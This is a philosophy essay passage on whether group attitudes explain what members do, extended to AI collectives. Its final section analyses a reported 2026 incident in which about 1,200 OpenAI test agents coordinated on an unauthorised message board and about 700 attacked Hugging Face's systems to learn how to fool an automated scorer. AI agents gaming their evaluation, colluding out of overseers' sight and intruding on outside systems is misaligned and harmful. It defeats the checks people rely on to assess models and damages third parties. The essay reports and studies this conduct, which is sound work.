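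Joan may have just as much power when the rules give her none. Suppose she donated the land and would sign the contract whatever the committee decided. The committee votes for r and she signs. If she ignored the vote, it didn't lead to her signing, so the committee's acceptance of r doesn't program for the signing, just as taking contraceptive pills doesn't program for a man's not becoming pregnant. If she signed because the committee asked her to, but would have signed on her own initiative after a vote against r, the acceptance does program for the signing. But it isn't a difference-maker, because Joan is like the person standing by with a hammer in case the flask doesn't crack.

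An outsider who saw only the vote and the signature could not distinguish these cases from a hall where the committee is really in charge. The minutes won't help either if the trustees always agree with Joan. The most useful evidence would be what she did after losing a vote.

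## Is programming relevance a demoted status for group attitudes?

When the village hall's committee accepted that it should replace the roof, Joan signed the contract. On the program model, the committee's acceptance explains her signing only because the trustees voted and one of them was almost certain to act on the result. The acceptance did not itself produce the signing. Jackson and Pettit also concede that facts about individuals are more fundamental than facts about groups. A critic may therefore say that they give group attitudes only an inferior place in social explanation.

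### Could the votes explain the signing instead?

An individualist can add that we don't need the group's attitude, because a fact about the members' votes can replace it. In all 64 ways the trustees could vote, the committee accepts r exactly when at least two trustees vote for p (the roof needs replacing) and at least two vote for q (the hall can afford a new one). So "at least two trustees voted for each proposition" programs for the signing whenever "the committee accepts r" does, and it mentions only people and their votes.

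But this description is as general as the one it replaces. It leaves out how each trustee voted, and any of 16 combinations of votes would make it true. The individualist has therefore renamed the higher-level property, as someone might by replacing "temperature" with "average energy of motion" in explaining why a flask cracked. An explanation without the property would have to cite particular votes, and we couldn't learn from it that other votes would also have led to a signing.

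The two descriptions also match only while the voting rule stays the same. If the trustees began voting directly on r, the committee would accept r in ten of the 64 profiles rather than 16, and the individualist would need a new description, "at least two trustees voted for r". Under either rule, acceptance leads the committee to sign a contract, cancel bookings and save its money. The individualist could try to cover every rule by saying that the trustees voted in whatever way then counted as accepting r, but that description mentions the committee's acceptance again.

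The individualist is still right that this reply does not show that the committee has a mind. It shows only that one of the committee's properties explains what somebody did.

### The same test for persons

Joan voted for p because she believed that the roof needed replacing. By Jackson and Pettit's test, neural activity produced her vote, and her belief only programmed for it, by ensuring that some suitable activity or other was present. So if programming is an inferior way to be relevant, her belief is relevant in an inferior way too. The parity argument is that whatever demotes the attitudes of groups also demotes those of persons.

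The argument works against people who want to demote only group attitudes. Elster, for example, wants social scientists to explain events by what individuals believe and desire, so he can't dismiss the committee's acceptance of r just because something at a lower level produced the effect. The argument has less force against Kim, who thought that properties that produce nothing are idle and could demote both group and individual attitudes. Kim could avoid demoting Joan's belief by identifying it with the neural state that plays its role. But then we could also identify the committee's acceptance with the votes that play its role, so the two would still have the same status.

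The parity between group and personal attitudes is in the kind of relevance they have, and they can still differ in reliability. When Joan decides to raise her hand, it nearly always goes up, but when a committee without a clerk accepts r, there may be only a 27% chance that anybody will sign.

### Does causal power drain away?

The philosopher Ned Block used a similar comparison against Kim. In Kim's argument, an intention loses its causal power to the neural properties on which it supervenes. But neural properties supervene on biochemical ones, which supervene on atomic ones, which supervene on the properties of elementary particles. Block (2003) points out in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* that the argument therefore seems to take causal power from the neurons as well, and so on down. Only properties at the bottom level of physics would then cause anything, and if there is no bottom level,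 nothing would.

Block thinks this refutes Kim's exclusion principle, because physicists don't know whether there is a bottom level, but nobody seriously doubts that some things cause others. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer making the absurd argument that his client owes no damages, since cancer never causes death if matter has no bottom level, and physicists have not ruled that out. Someone might doubt that draining at every level would leave no causation at all, because this step involves reasoning about an infinite series. Block answers that the lawyer's case would then depend on an open question in logic as well as one in physics, which would not make it stronger.

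Kim had replied to an earlier version of the objection by arguing that Socrates' pain and the state of his neurons are both properties of Socrates, so causal power does not pass from a person to smaller things such as cells. Block accepts this but thinks causal power could still drain from Socrates' mental properties to his neurological and atomic ones.

Kim's other reply relied on properties he called micro-based. Something has a micro-based property when it consists of parts that have certain properties and stand in certain relations. Kim identified the micro-based property with that arrangement of parts. For example, if being water is the same property as being H2O, then being water can't lose its causal power to being H2O. But according to *Kim's toppling house of cards*, Paul Noordhof objected that the causal powers of micro-based properties still seem to drain down to the properties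 of the parts.

Block's own objection is that one property can have several compositions. Diamond and glass are both rigid, although the atoms in diamond form a crystal and those in glass don't. Rigid bodies obey the same law of motion whatever they are made of, and that law explains why a bicycle turns when its rider leans. Rigidity therefore seems to be a single property with causal powers, and it can't be identical with any one arrangement of atoms. Kim usually dealt with such cases by splitting the higher-level property. He suggested that if Martians had brains with very different wiring, we shouldn't expect laws about human pain to hold for Martian pain.

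If we treated the committee's acceptance of r in this way, we would have 16 properties, one for each combination of votes. These distinctions wouldn't help explain the signing, because the clerk asks the trustees to sign in every case. But they might help explain whether the committee keeps to its decision. If only Joan personally accepts r, the committee may drop the project when the price rises, while a unanimous committee might carry on. Similarly, diamond and glass are both rigid and obey the same laws of motion, but they break in different ways. So whether we should treat the committee's acceptance as one property may depend on what we want to explain.

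Kim replied to Block that same year in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, describing his argument as directed at one popular view of how the mind relates to the body. But no step from neurons to particles depends on anything special about minds. So an individualist who wants to say that causal power drains from committees to people, but no further, needs a different argument.

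Jackson and Pettit can stop efficacy from draining down to lower levels by making it relative to the levels we are comparing. They have room to do this because, as *Beyond Program Explanation* notes, Pettit's model leaves open the level at which effects are produced. On this view, the committee's acceptance lacks efficacy only in the way that Joan's belief does.

### Members have reasons and neurons don't

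The reasons of a group's members underlie the group's reasons, whereas only physiology underlies a person's reasons. In *Groups as fictional agents*, the philosopher Lars Moen (2023) argues that this difference ruins the comparison between groups and persons, because "individuals are strategic agents, while neurons are not".

Moen starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that we should ascribe no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit accept it too. They think some groups need attitudes of their own, because no fair procedure can guarantee that the majority's judgments will be consistent. Moen agrees about the procedures but denies that the group therefore controls what it thinks. He argues that individuals control the group's attitudes in two ways.

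One way is to set the agenda. In the profile where only Joan accepts r, r fails by two votes to one if the trustees vote on it directly, but passes if they vote on p and q. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the outcome.

The other way is to vote strategically. Moen cites a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes, every procedure except dictatorship sometimes gives somebody a reason to vote insincerely. Owen, who believes p but not q, could have stopped the new roof by voting against p. Moen infers that if Owen votes honestly, he must care more about the committee's judgment on p than about r. Moen calls such preferences reason-oriented and calls preferences about the conclusion outcome-oriented. In his example, which has the same structure as the hall's, the group accepts the conclusion under either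 procedure if both dissenters have reason-oriented preferences, and rejects it under either procedure if both have outcome-oriented ones. He concludes that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine the outcome.

But this result requires the dissenters to have the same priorities. Suppose Owen cares most about stopping the new roof, while Nadia, who believes q but not p, cares most about having the committee accept q. If the trustees vote on p and q, Owen votes against p, p fails, and the committee rejects r. If they vote directly on r, Nadia votes for it because that is the only sure way to commit the committee to q. With Joan's vote, r passes. The same people with the same beliefs and priorities get opposite results under different procedures, so we can't explain the outcome by their preferences alone. Moen can treat the procedure as part of the environment the members respond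 to. But then his explanation includes the group's organization, just as an explanation of Mary's grade has to include the curve.

If the trustees care only about r, there are six profiles out of 64 in which at least one of them could get a result she likes better by voting insincerely while the others vote honestly. These are the profiles in which the committee accepts r but only one trustee does, and they are exactly the cases that List and Pettit use to show that a committee's view can differ from the view of most of its members. A trustee who rejects r and cares about nothing else never gets a worse result by voting against both p and q, so she can do so every time without knowing whether she is in one of the six.

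Moen also describes a case in which a group rejects something that all its members believe. Suppose all three trustees can see that the roof needs replacing, but Owen and Nadia don't want a new one because they think the hall can't afford it, so they vote against p, and it fails. If we think of the committee as an agent that has seen the evidence, its judgment is baffling, and we can understand it only by looking at the members' motives.

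We sometimes have to look beneath a person's reasons too. After a stroke, some patients sincerely deny that their left arm is paralysed, and their doctors explain the denial by damage to the brain. These patients are still agents, so a committee doesn't cease to be an agent just because we can't always make sense of its judgments from its own point of view. But in Moen's case, unlike the stroke, nothing has broken down. If members often voted like this, we would have little reason to call the results beliefs.

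### Does a second set of reasons weaken the first?

Moen's arguments about agendas and voting concern how a group forms its judgments, whereas the program model is about what those judgments explain. An advertisement may make a man want a car, but his wanting it still explains why he visits the dealer. Likewise, if Owen arranged the agenda so that r would fail, his scheming explains why the committee rejected r, and the committee's rejection explains why nobody signed. Moen does have an answer to List and Pettit's claim that groups control their own judgments, but the committee's attitude can program for that outcome even if their claim is false.

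The members' reasons therefore usually add a second good explanation. Jackson and Pettit's argument against always preferring more detail applies whether the details are about neurons or people's motives. The two explanations compete only if the members would have acted on their own reasons whatever the committee decided, as Joan would if she ignored the vote.

Members' reasons can even be part of how the group's attitude takes effect. Joan signs because she believes that the committee has accepted r and thinks that she should carry out its decisions, whereas neurons don't fire because they believe that the person has made a decision. Joan's belief also depends on what the committee does. If the committee had rejected r, the chair would have announced the rejection and Joan would not have believed that it had accepted r. A critic could reply that her belief would have the same effect if no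 group agent existed, just as a child who believes in Santa Claus may go to bed early although there is no Santa. But the cases differ, because the child's belief doesn't depend on anything Santa does.

### Four kinds of standing

Whether programming gives a group's attitudes a lower status depends on what we mean by status. We could mean that the attitudes produce their effects, that we need to cite them to answer some questions, that they help us predict and change what happens, or that they are real attitudes and not a useful fiction.

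On Jackson and Pettit's view, neither group attitudes nor Joan's beliefs produce their effects. Someone who wants to say that a committee's decision caused the signing has to adopt another theory of causation, such as the view that causes are difference-makers.

The program model supports the claim that we need group attitudes to answer some questions. Suppose all three trustees voted for both p and q, and we ask why somebody would still have signed if one of them had voted differently. The members' motives, taken one at a time, don't answer this question. We have to cite what those other combinations of votes have in common, which is that the committee would still have accepted r. We could describe this as a fact about votes, but it would be the same higher-level property.

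The model also supports some predictions. If the hall's clerk makes sure that somebody signs, a roofer who hears that the committee has accepted r can order slates without knowing anything about the trustees. But he may not be able to predict the decision itself, because strategic voters may reject p even if a surveyor's report that the roof is unsound would lead us to expect a rational agent to accept it.

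Changing a group's attitude changes an effect only if the effect depends on that attitude, and programming doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a neighbour wants to stop the contract in the profile where only Joan accepts r. If he persuades Joan not to sign, the chance that somebody will sign falls only from 99.9% to 99%, because the clerk will ask the others. If he persuades the trustees to vote again and Owen to vote against p, the committee will reject r and almost certainly nobody will sign. But if Joan would sign whatever the committee decided, a second vote wouldn't stop her, even if the committee's acceptance of r did program for the signing.

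### Are group agents useful fictions?

The program model leaves open whether a group's attitudes are real. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit distinguishes and rejects three versions of the view that group agents are fictions:

- Talk of a group's beliefs may be a metaphor. Moen cites the English philosopher Anthony Quinton, for whom ascribing a mental state to a group was an indirect way of ascribing it to the members.
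- It may be a way to refer to those who represent the group. Thomas Hobbes thought that a group can speak only through a person or a body authorized to speak for it, and that an assembly's voice is that of its majority.
- It may be a modelling device. Scholars of international relations often treat states as agents with beliefs and desires, although few think that a state really has them.

Pettit accepts that talk about what the bond market wants is metaphorical. But he thinks Hobbes overlooked that a majority's judgments might be inconsistent, in which case no assembly could simply speak with the majority's voice. Pettit relies on Dennett's account of agency to argue against the view that group agents are only a modelling device. On that account, a system is an agent if we can reliably interpret it as one, so a company is an agent if a model of it as an agent keeps predicting what it does.

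Moen thinks all three fictions can be useful but are only fictions. He argues that successful interpretation isn't enough when we can explain the same behaviour by the members' reasons. He had already argued against realism in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), on the grounds that realists overlook how members interact strategically. By contrast, the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argues in *Groups as Agents* that we should treat certain groups as agents and hold them morally accountable.

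A fictionalist can accept everything the program model implies about the village hall. The committee really did have majorities for p and for q, and these ensured that somebody would sign. The fictionalist denies only that these majorities amount to a belief. A state can ensure an effect without being a belief, as the temperature of boiling water does when it ensures that a flask will crack.

The dispute then depends largely on what "need" means in Moen's principle. Someone who knew the trustees' beliefs, their priorities and the voting rule could work out what the committee would decide without ascribing beliefs to it. But donors, banks and roofers rarely know these things, and they manage well by treating the committee as an agent. Moen would say this shows only that the fiction is useful. Pettit would say the committee is an agent if interpreting it as one is reliable. On Pettit's standard,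 some committees can be agents while others are not, and a committee could stop being an agent if its members began voting tactically.

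## Can the attitudes of an AI collective explain what it does?

An AI collective is a group whose members are AI agents. Most of these agents now run on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. The agents can also act, for instance by sending messages or placing orders. When several of them work on a task together, we can ask, as we did about the trustees of the village hall, whether the group has a plan or judgment of its own and whether citing it explains what the members do.

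### From companies to AI systems

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares companies with AI systems and argues that both can be agents because they can meet the conditions for agency that he and Pettit set out. Agents can therefore have at least three kinds of hardware: biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in companies. List even suggests that a company is a special case of an AI system, one whose hardware consists of people. An AI collective combines electronic and social hardware. Its members are electronic, but their messages and shared files serve the same function as a committee's votes and minutes.

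List also sets out an argument for taking group agents to be real:

1. We can't make sense of what certain organized groups do without ascribing agency to them.
2. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to think that these groups really are agents.

He applies this to firms and states but not to the pedestrians on a street. He also thinks that acting together isn't enough to make a group agent. When workers go on strike, they coordinate and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individual workers. By this standard, AI agents don't form a group agent just by dividing up a job.

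A single robot's designers influence what it believes, as parents influence a child, but the robot's beliefs don't supervene on theirs. A committee's attitudes do supervene on its members' attitudes, and an AI collective is like a committee in this respect, since its plan can't change unless something changes in the agents or in the records they share. List and Pettit's claim that a group's attitude can depend on its members without matching theirs question by question therefore also applies to AI collectives.

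Much of the later discussion is about blame. For example, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* disputes List's proposal that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take over its liability. The programme for the University of Oxford's 2025 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* included a talk on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

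*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts sceptics about group agents with realists who share List's view that social science can't do without them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses the doubt that a language model has stable beliefs, since it may answer the same question differently for different users, and treats this as "largely an empirical matter". If the members of an AI collective have no stable beliefs, the parity argument loses much of its value, because it would only show that the group's attitudes are no worse than its members' doubtful ones. But the group could also be steadier than its members. If agents keep consulting a plan in a shared file, the plan may last for weeks while each agent's answers vary from hour to hour.

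### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a more exact criterion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when we can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint action as the rational pursuit of a goal. Their main example is actor-critic, a machine learning method with two components. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest score predicted by the critic, and the critic's only goal is to predict the reward accurately.

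Suppose action A would bring a reward of 3 and action B a reward of 5. An accurate critic predicts these figures, and the actor chooses B. If somebody raises the reward for A to 8, the critic's prediction changes and the actor switches to A. Neither part is trying to get the reward, but the pair acts like a single agent that is trying to get it. Jørgensen and colleagues explain this by showing that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model, meaning roughly that it leaves out detail but preserves the causal relations.

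In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the pair's pursuit of reward programs for its choice of B. Any accurate critic, paired with any actor that follows its predictions, would have led to the same choice. The example also shows that a collective can have a goal that none of its members has, which makes the subject important for safety. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems might form a larger agent by accident.

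Their criterion needs to exclude trivial cases, because we can treat anything as rationally pursuing a goal if the goal ranks all outcomes equally. For example, a stone would count as a perfect agent if we took it to be indifferent to where it lies. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least some settings. They don't claim to have captured everything that philosophers mean by agency. List requires more, because he thinks that being an agent consists in having the right states. He regards our success in interpreting a system as an agent as good evidence that it is one.

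### Twenty copies of one model

The village hall committee's judgment could differ from those of most of its members because the trustees disagreed with one another. AI agents, by contrast, are often copies of one model working under one prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Suppose a chain of clinics uses 20 such copies to buy supplies, and in one month nearly all of them order rubber gloves from a firm called Larkin. This need not mean that the group has decided to buy from Larkin, just as 20 alarm clocks set for seven ring together without deciding anything. If the model tends to choose the cheapest offer, each agent would have ordered from Larkin even if it had been the only one.

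If three copies of a model replace the village hall's trustees, read the same file and always give the same answers, only four of the 64 ways to vote can occur. The copies all accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither. The committee accepts r in only one of these cases, and in that case all three members accept it too. The committee's acceptance still programs for the signing of the contract, but so does any one member's acceptance. This is the redundant realism that Pettit wants to avoid.

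Copies don't have to be this uniform. If one read only the surveyor's report and another only the accounts, they could disagree about the roof, and the committee could again accept r although most members reject it. So the difficulty comes less from the agents being copies than from their having the same information and instructions.

When agents act alike, there are three explanations to separate:

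- **Shared model and prompt.** Each agent acts as it does because of features that it has individually, and it would act in the same way alone.
- **Pattern of communication.** The agents influence one another, for instance by copying the last order they saw, but nothing sets a goal for the group.
- **Joint plan.** The agents have settled on something for the group to do, they share out the work accordingly, and they adjust when something goes wrong.

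Any of these can involve a programming property. If every copy favours Larkin, then having 20 such copies do the buying ensures that Larkin will get orders, whichever of them happens to need gloves. That is a property of the group, but it is not an attitude, just as the number of cars in a crowded neighbourhood is not an attitude. Only the joint plan is a plausible attitude of the group itself. So showing that the orders were bound to happen is not enough to show that a group attitude explains them.

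### Changing the plan, the members and the prompt

Suppose the 20 agents have written in a shared file that they will send every order for gloves to Larkin so that they get a bulk discount. Their shared prompt tells them to buy at the lowest price, and Larkin is usually the cheapest. To learn what the plan explains, we could run many trials and vary one thing at a time. We could replace the agents with copies of another model in some trials, change the plan in others, and remove the shared prompt in others.

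Here are some imaginary results for the plan and the prompt, giving the chance that an order for gloves goes to Larkin:

| | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **With the plan** | 95% | 93% |
| **Without the plan** | 90% | 5% |

The plan programs for the orders, since at least 93% go to Larkin whenever the plan is in force. But where the prompt is present, the plan isn't the difference-maker, because 90% would have gone to Larkin without it. Nor is the prompt the difference-maker where the plan is present, because removing it lowers the figure by only two points. Each is a backup for the other, like the hammer held ready beside the flask. Having either the plan or the prompt makes a large difference across the whole table, but this either-or property tells us little about why this team bought from Larkin.

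The figures also show how weak the evidence of similar behaviour can be. Suppose that half of all teams have such a plan, and we learn that one team has placed an order with Larkin. If the team has the prompt, the probability that it also has the plan rises from 50% to

95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

If the team doesn't have the prompt, the same order raises the probability to 93 / (93 + 5), or about 95%. By the usual statistical standards, we would need over 400 orders from teams of each kind to tell 95% from 90% reliably, but ten of each would normally be enough to tell 93% from 5%. So removing the prompt is a far better way to test whether the plan does anything than watching more orders under the prompt.

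Suppose we instead edit the file so that it names a slightly more expensive firm, Ashdown, and 85% of orders now go there even though the prompt is still in place. Then the plan governs which firm gets the orders. If the orders had stayed with Larkin, the plan would have had as little influence as minutes that nobody reads. The plan makes a large difference compared with another plan, although it made little difference compared with having no plan. As with Sophie the pigeon and the crimson disk, whether it makes a difference depends on which alternative we think is closest.

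Replacing the members tests whether the plan would have worked no matter how the group realized it. If copies of another company's model follow the file just as reliably, the plan programs for the orders over a wide range of realizers. If only the original model follows it, the explanation has to mention the model as well.

None of these trials can isolate the plan completely, because changing a plan usually changes the members too. Each agent has to read the new plan, and its reasons for acting are then different. With AI agents, it is also harder to tell the plan from the prompt, since both reach them as text. The file is the group's own plan only if the agents adopted it themselves and can revise it. If a manager at the clinics had written it, it would be a second prompt. It therefore helps to check what happens when the plan fails. If Larkin runs out of gloves, an agent that only has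 a habit will keep ordering or give up. A group with a plan should amend the file, and other agents should take over from one that has forgotten to order.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied communication without a plan. They repeatedly paired agents at random within populations of 24 copies of one language model. In each meeting, both agents chose a name from a list of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five meetings, and its prompt described a game with one other player, without mentioning a population.

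The populations nevertheless settled on a single name, by the 15th round for three of the four models. Populations as large as 200 also reached agreement. An agent whose recent meetings all succeeded with one name almost always keeps using it. In tests on Llama-3.1-70B, agents that had matched twice on M chose M again 99.9% of the time, and those that had matched twice on Q chose Q again 98.9% of the time. Having settled on M is therefore a programming property of the population, because whichever two agents meet next will almost certainly both say M. Copies of the same model that had settled on Q would say Q, so the shared model can't explain the difference by itself.

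The property is still not an attitude. No agent has a concept of a population, so none can want agreement across the population or try to maintain it. The convention is more like a path across a field, which lasts because each walker finds it easiest to follow.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also found what they call collective bias. They gave agents a choice between just Q and M, and checked that an agent with no memories had no preference (Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials). Yet populations settled on M more often than on Q. The bias appeared by the third meeting, when agents chose M about 56% of the time. It came from how agents responded to two failures in a row. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M in 84.8% of cases, but an agent with the reverse history chose Q in only 45.1%.

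The bias in this result belongs to the members too, though it can easily look like it belongs only to the group. Each copy has the lopsided response all along, but we can't see it by testing a copy that has no memories. The population gives its members the memories that bring the response out. So the explanation combines the first two on the list, the shared model and the pattern of communication.

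In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) tried to explain the group's behavior by the shared model alone. They argued that the models recognize the game from their training and reproduce conventions found there. When they showed a model the prompt and asked about it, the model identified a coordination game and advised repeating whatever name had just succeeded.

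In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that this advice would prevent a population from agreeing, since different pairs would first succeed with different names and then stick to them. They also pointed to experiments in which they added agents that always used the other name. Enough of these agents could overturn the convention, which wouldn't happen if the models were heading for an outcome they had memorized. For one model, about 2% of the population was enough to overturn a weak convention, while another model required a majority of 67%.

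The reply is convincing about the outcome, which the models can't simply have remembered, but the strategies that lead to it may still come from training, as Flint Ashery and colleagues allow. Their other evidence is more relevant to group attitudes. They asked each model five times whether it thought it was playing against a single player or a population, and every answer was a single player. They offer this as a sign that the models weren't drawing on the published research, which mostly concerns large populations, but it is equally good evidence that the agents had no joint plan.

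### Copies that have to differ

Agents succeed in the naming game by being alike, but *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which being alike is a handicap. Each agent in a group proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the group's size, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

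Suppose the target is 50 and ten agents each propose 4. The total is 40, which is too low. If they all go up by 2, the total is 60, which is too high, and if they all go back down, they are where they started. They can hit the target if five go up by 2 and five stay at 4, but identical agents that reason identically have no way to arrange this. In 7,150 preliminary runs with copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

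In the main experiments, Riedl compared three prompts for groups of ten. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. He then measured synergy, which is information about what will happen next that the agents' guesses carry together but no single guess carries alone. To rule out chance, he compared the results with data in which he had shuffled the agents' identities or shifted their guesses in time.

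Groups with the plain prompt showed synergy over time but little coordination between members. Personas made the agents differ in stable ways, and the added instruction also made these differences complementary. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that neither this synergy nor the agents' alignment on the common target predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014).

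Riedl describes the groups with the third prompt as integrated and goal-directed. But the agents can't exchange messages, so they can't adopt a joint plan, and each agent got its aim separately, from its prompt. The group does correct its errors, a little like List and Pettit's robot setting cylinders upright, but the experimenter's software adds up the numbers and announces the result. By Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion, such a group might well count as one agent if a model that treats it as aiming at the target predicts its guesses. By List's conditions, it is much less clear that the group has a goal beyond its members' goals.

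The experiment doesn't establish a programming property either. A division between agents that move and agents that stay put probably does program for success, since the group would reach the target with many different divisions. But Riedl measures how well some states predict later ones, and he makes no causal claim beyond the order in time. To show programming, he would have to exchange members or reassign their roles and see whether the group still succeeded. He does show that the prompt matters while the model stays the same, which is one part of the test for the clinics. He also shows that copies of the model will take up different roles if their prompts give them some reason to differ.

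### The Hugging Face incident

The agents in both experiments had little to do and could exchange at most a letter or a number. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing much more capable agents on cybersecurity tasks when they began to communicate without permission. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model was a prototype the company never intended to release.

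Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

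A shared model and similar instructions clearly explain part of this. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. All or nearly all had tasks from the same test. The agent that started the main message board didn't know others had set up a different one five hours earlier, and researchers at OpenAI said the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. One researcher also said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents understood messages that seemed too terse for a stranger to follow. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks.

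But the model and the instructions were there from the start, so they can't explain why the attack grew when it did. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. By the afternoon, after one of them had reported a breakthrough and another had confirmed it, over 90% were. The message board explains the timing, and the shared model may explain why nearly every agent that read the news responded the same way. Each explanation provides something the other leaves out, as Jackson and Pettit would expect.

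The news could still have spread without any plan. Agents may have heard about an opportunity and taken it one by one, as people rush to a shop that is selling off its stock. Wijk and colleagues describe something more organized. One agent handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer became a coordinator. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. The agents developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to protect shared equipment. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would produce information for the others, which they called the "collective".

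These facts fit List's conditions better than anything in the two experiments. The board recorded what the agents had found out, the assignments set goals, and agents changed their approach when something didn't work. The project also continued after one agent passed it on to another, as we should expect if a plan programs for what the agents do.

But there are good reasons to hesitate to call the collective a group agent. Each agent had much the same aim, because a general way to fool the scorer would help it pass its own test. List doesn't count villagers who cooperate to provide a public good as a group agent, and they are in the same position. The sacrifices are weaker evidence than they look, because recruiters often approached agents with little budget left, and one told a recruit that it had nothing to lose because its own task was already spoiled. Many agents also seem to have been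 generally inclined to help their peers, and each copy of the model could have had that inclination individually.

It is also hard to say whose plan it would have been. The early coordinator played only a minor part in the attack and seems to have lost interest when it didn't lead where the coordinator had hoped. Other agents took over coordination, and some of the cooperation broke down in conflict. The records fit several plans, each with its own shifting coalition, better than one plan shared by all 1,200 agents.

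We can be more confident of the weaker claim that the state of the board programmed for the attack, whether or not that state amounted to an intention of the group. Once the board contained a call for help and a method that seemed to work, some agents were almost certain to act on them. If any one of the 700 had refused, others would probably have done its share.

To go further, we would need the comparisons in the table about Larkin, and the records supply only parts of them:

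- **The prompt without the plan.** OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, but the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed came from agents that had used the board or taken some part in the intrusion. We don't know how often agents that never saw the board tried anything similar on their own.
- **The plan with different members.** New batches of agents joined the attack very quickly, but nearly all were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied about 10% of the transcripts in the main search for agents that had used the board, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. This would make a Sol agent on the board roughly half as likely to join, which suggests that the model mattered. The inference is rough, because the second figure is an estimate and the Sol agents may have been active at other times.
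- **The members without the plan.** Early on 12 July a large number of agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. We can't treat this as an experiment in removing the plan, because many ordinary members stopped too, and the attack had not produced the information they wanted.

The evidence has other limits. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. They warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents in the attack coordinated. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Knowing this would tell us how much of it to attribute to the shared model.

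OpenAI could still run some of the missing comparisons in a sealed environment. It could give agents the same tasks with no way to communicate, let them communicate but block all assignments, or hand the coordinator's plan to a different model. Repeating the trials with the original members would be harder, because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and closed it to its own researchers.
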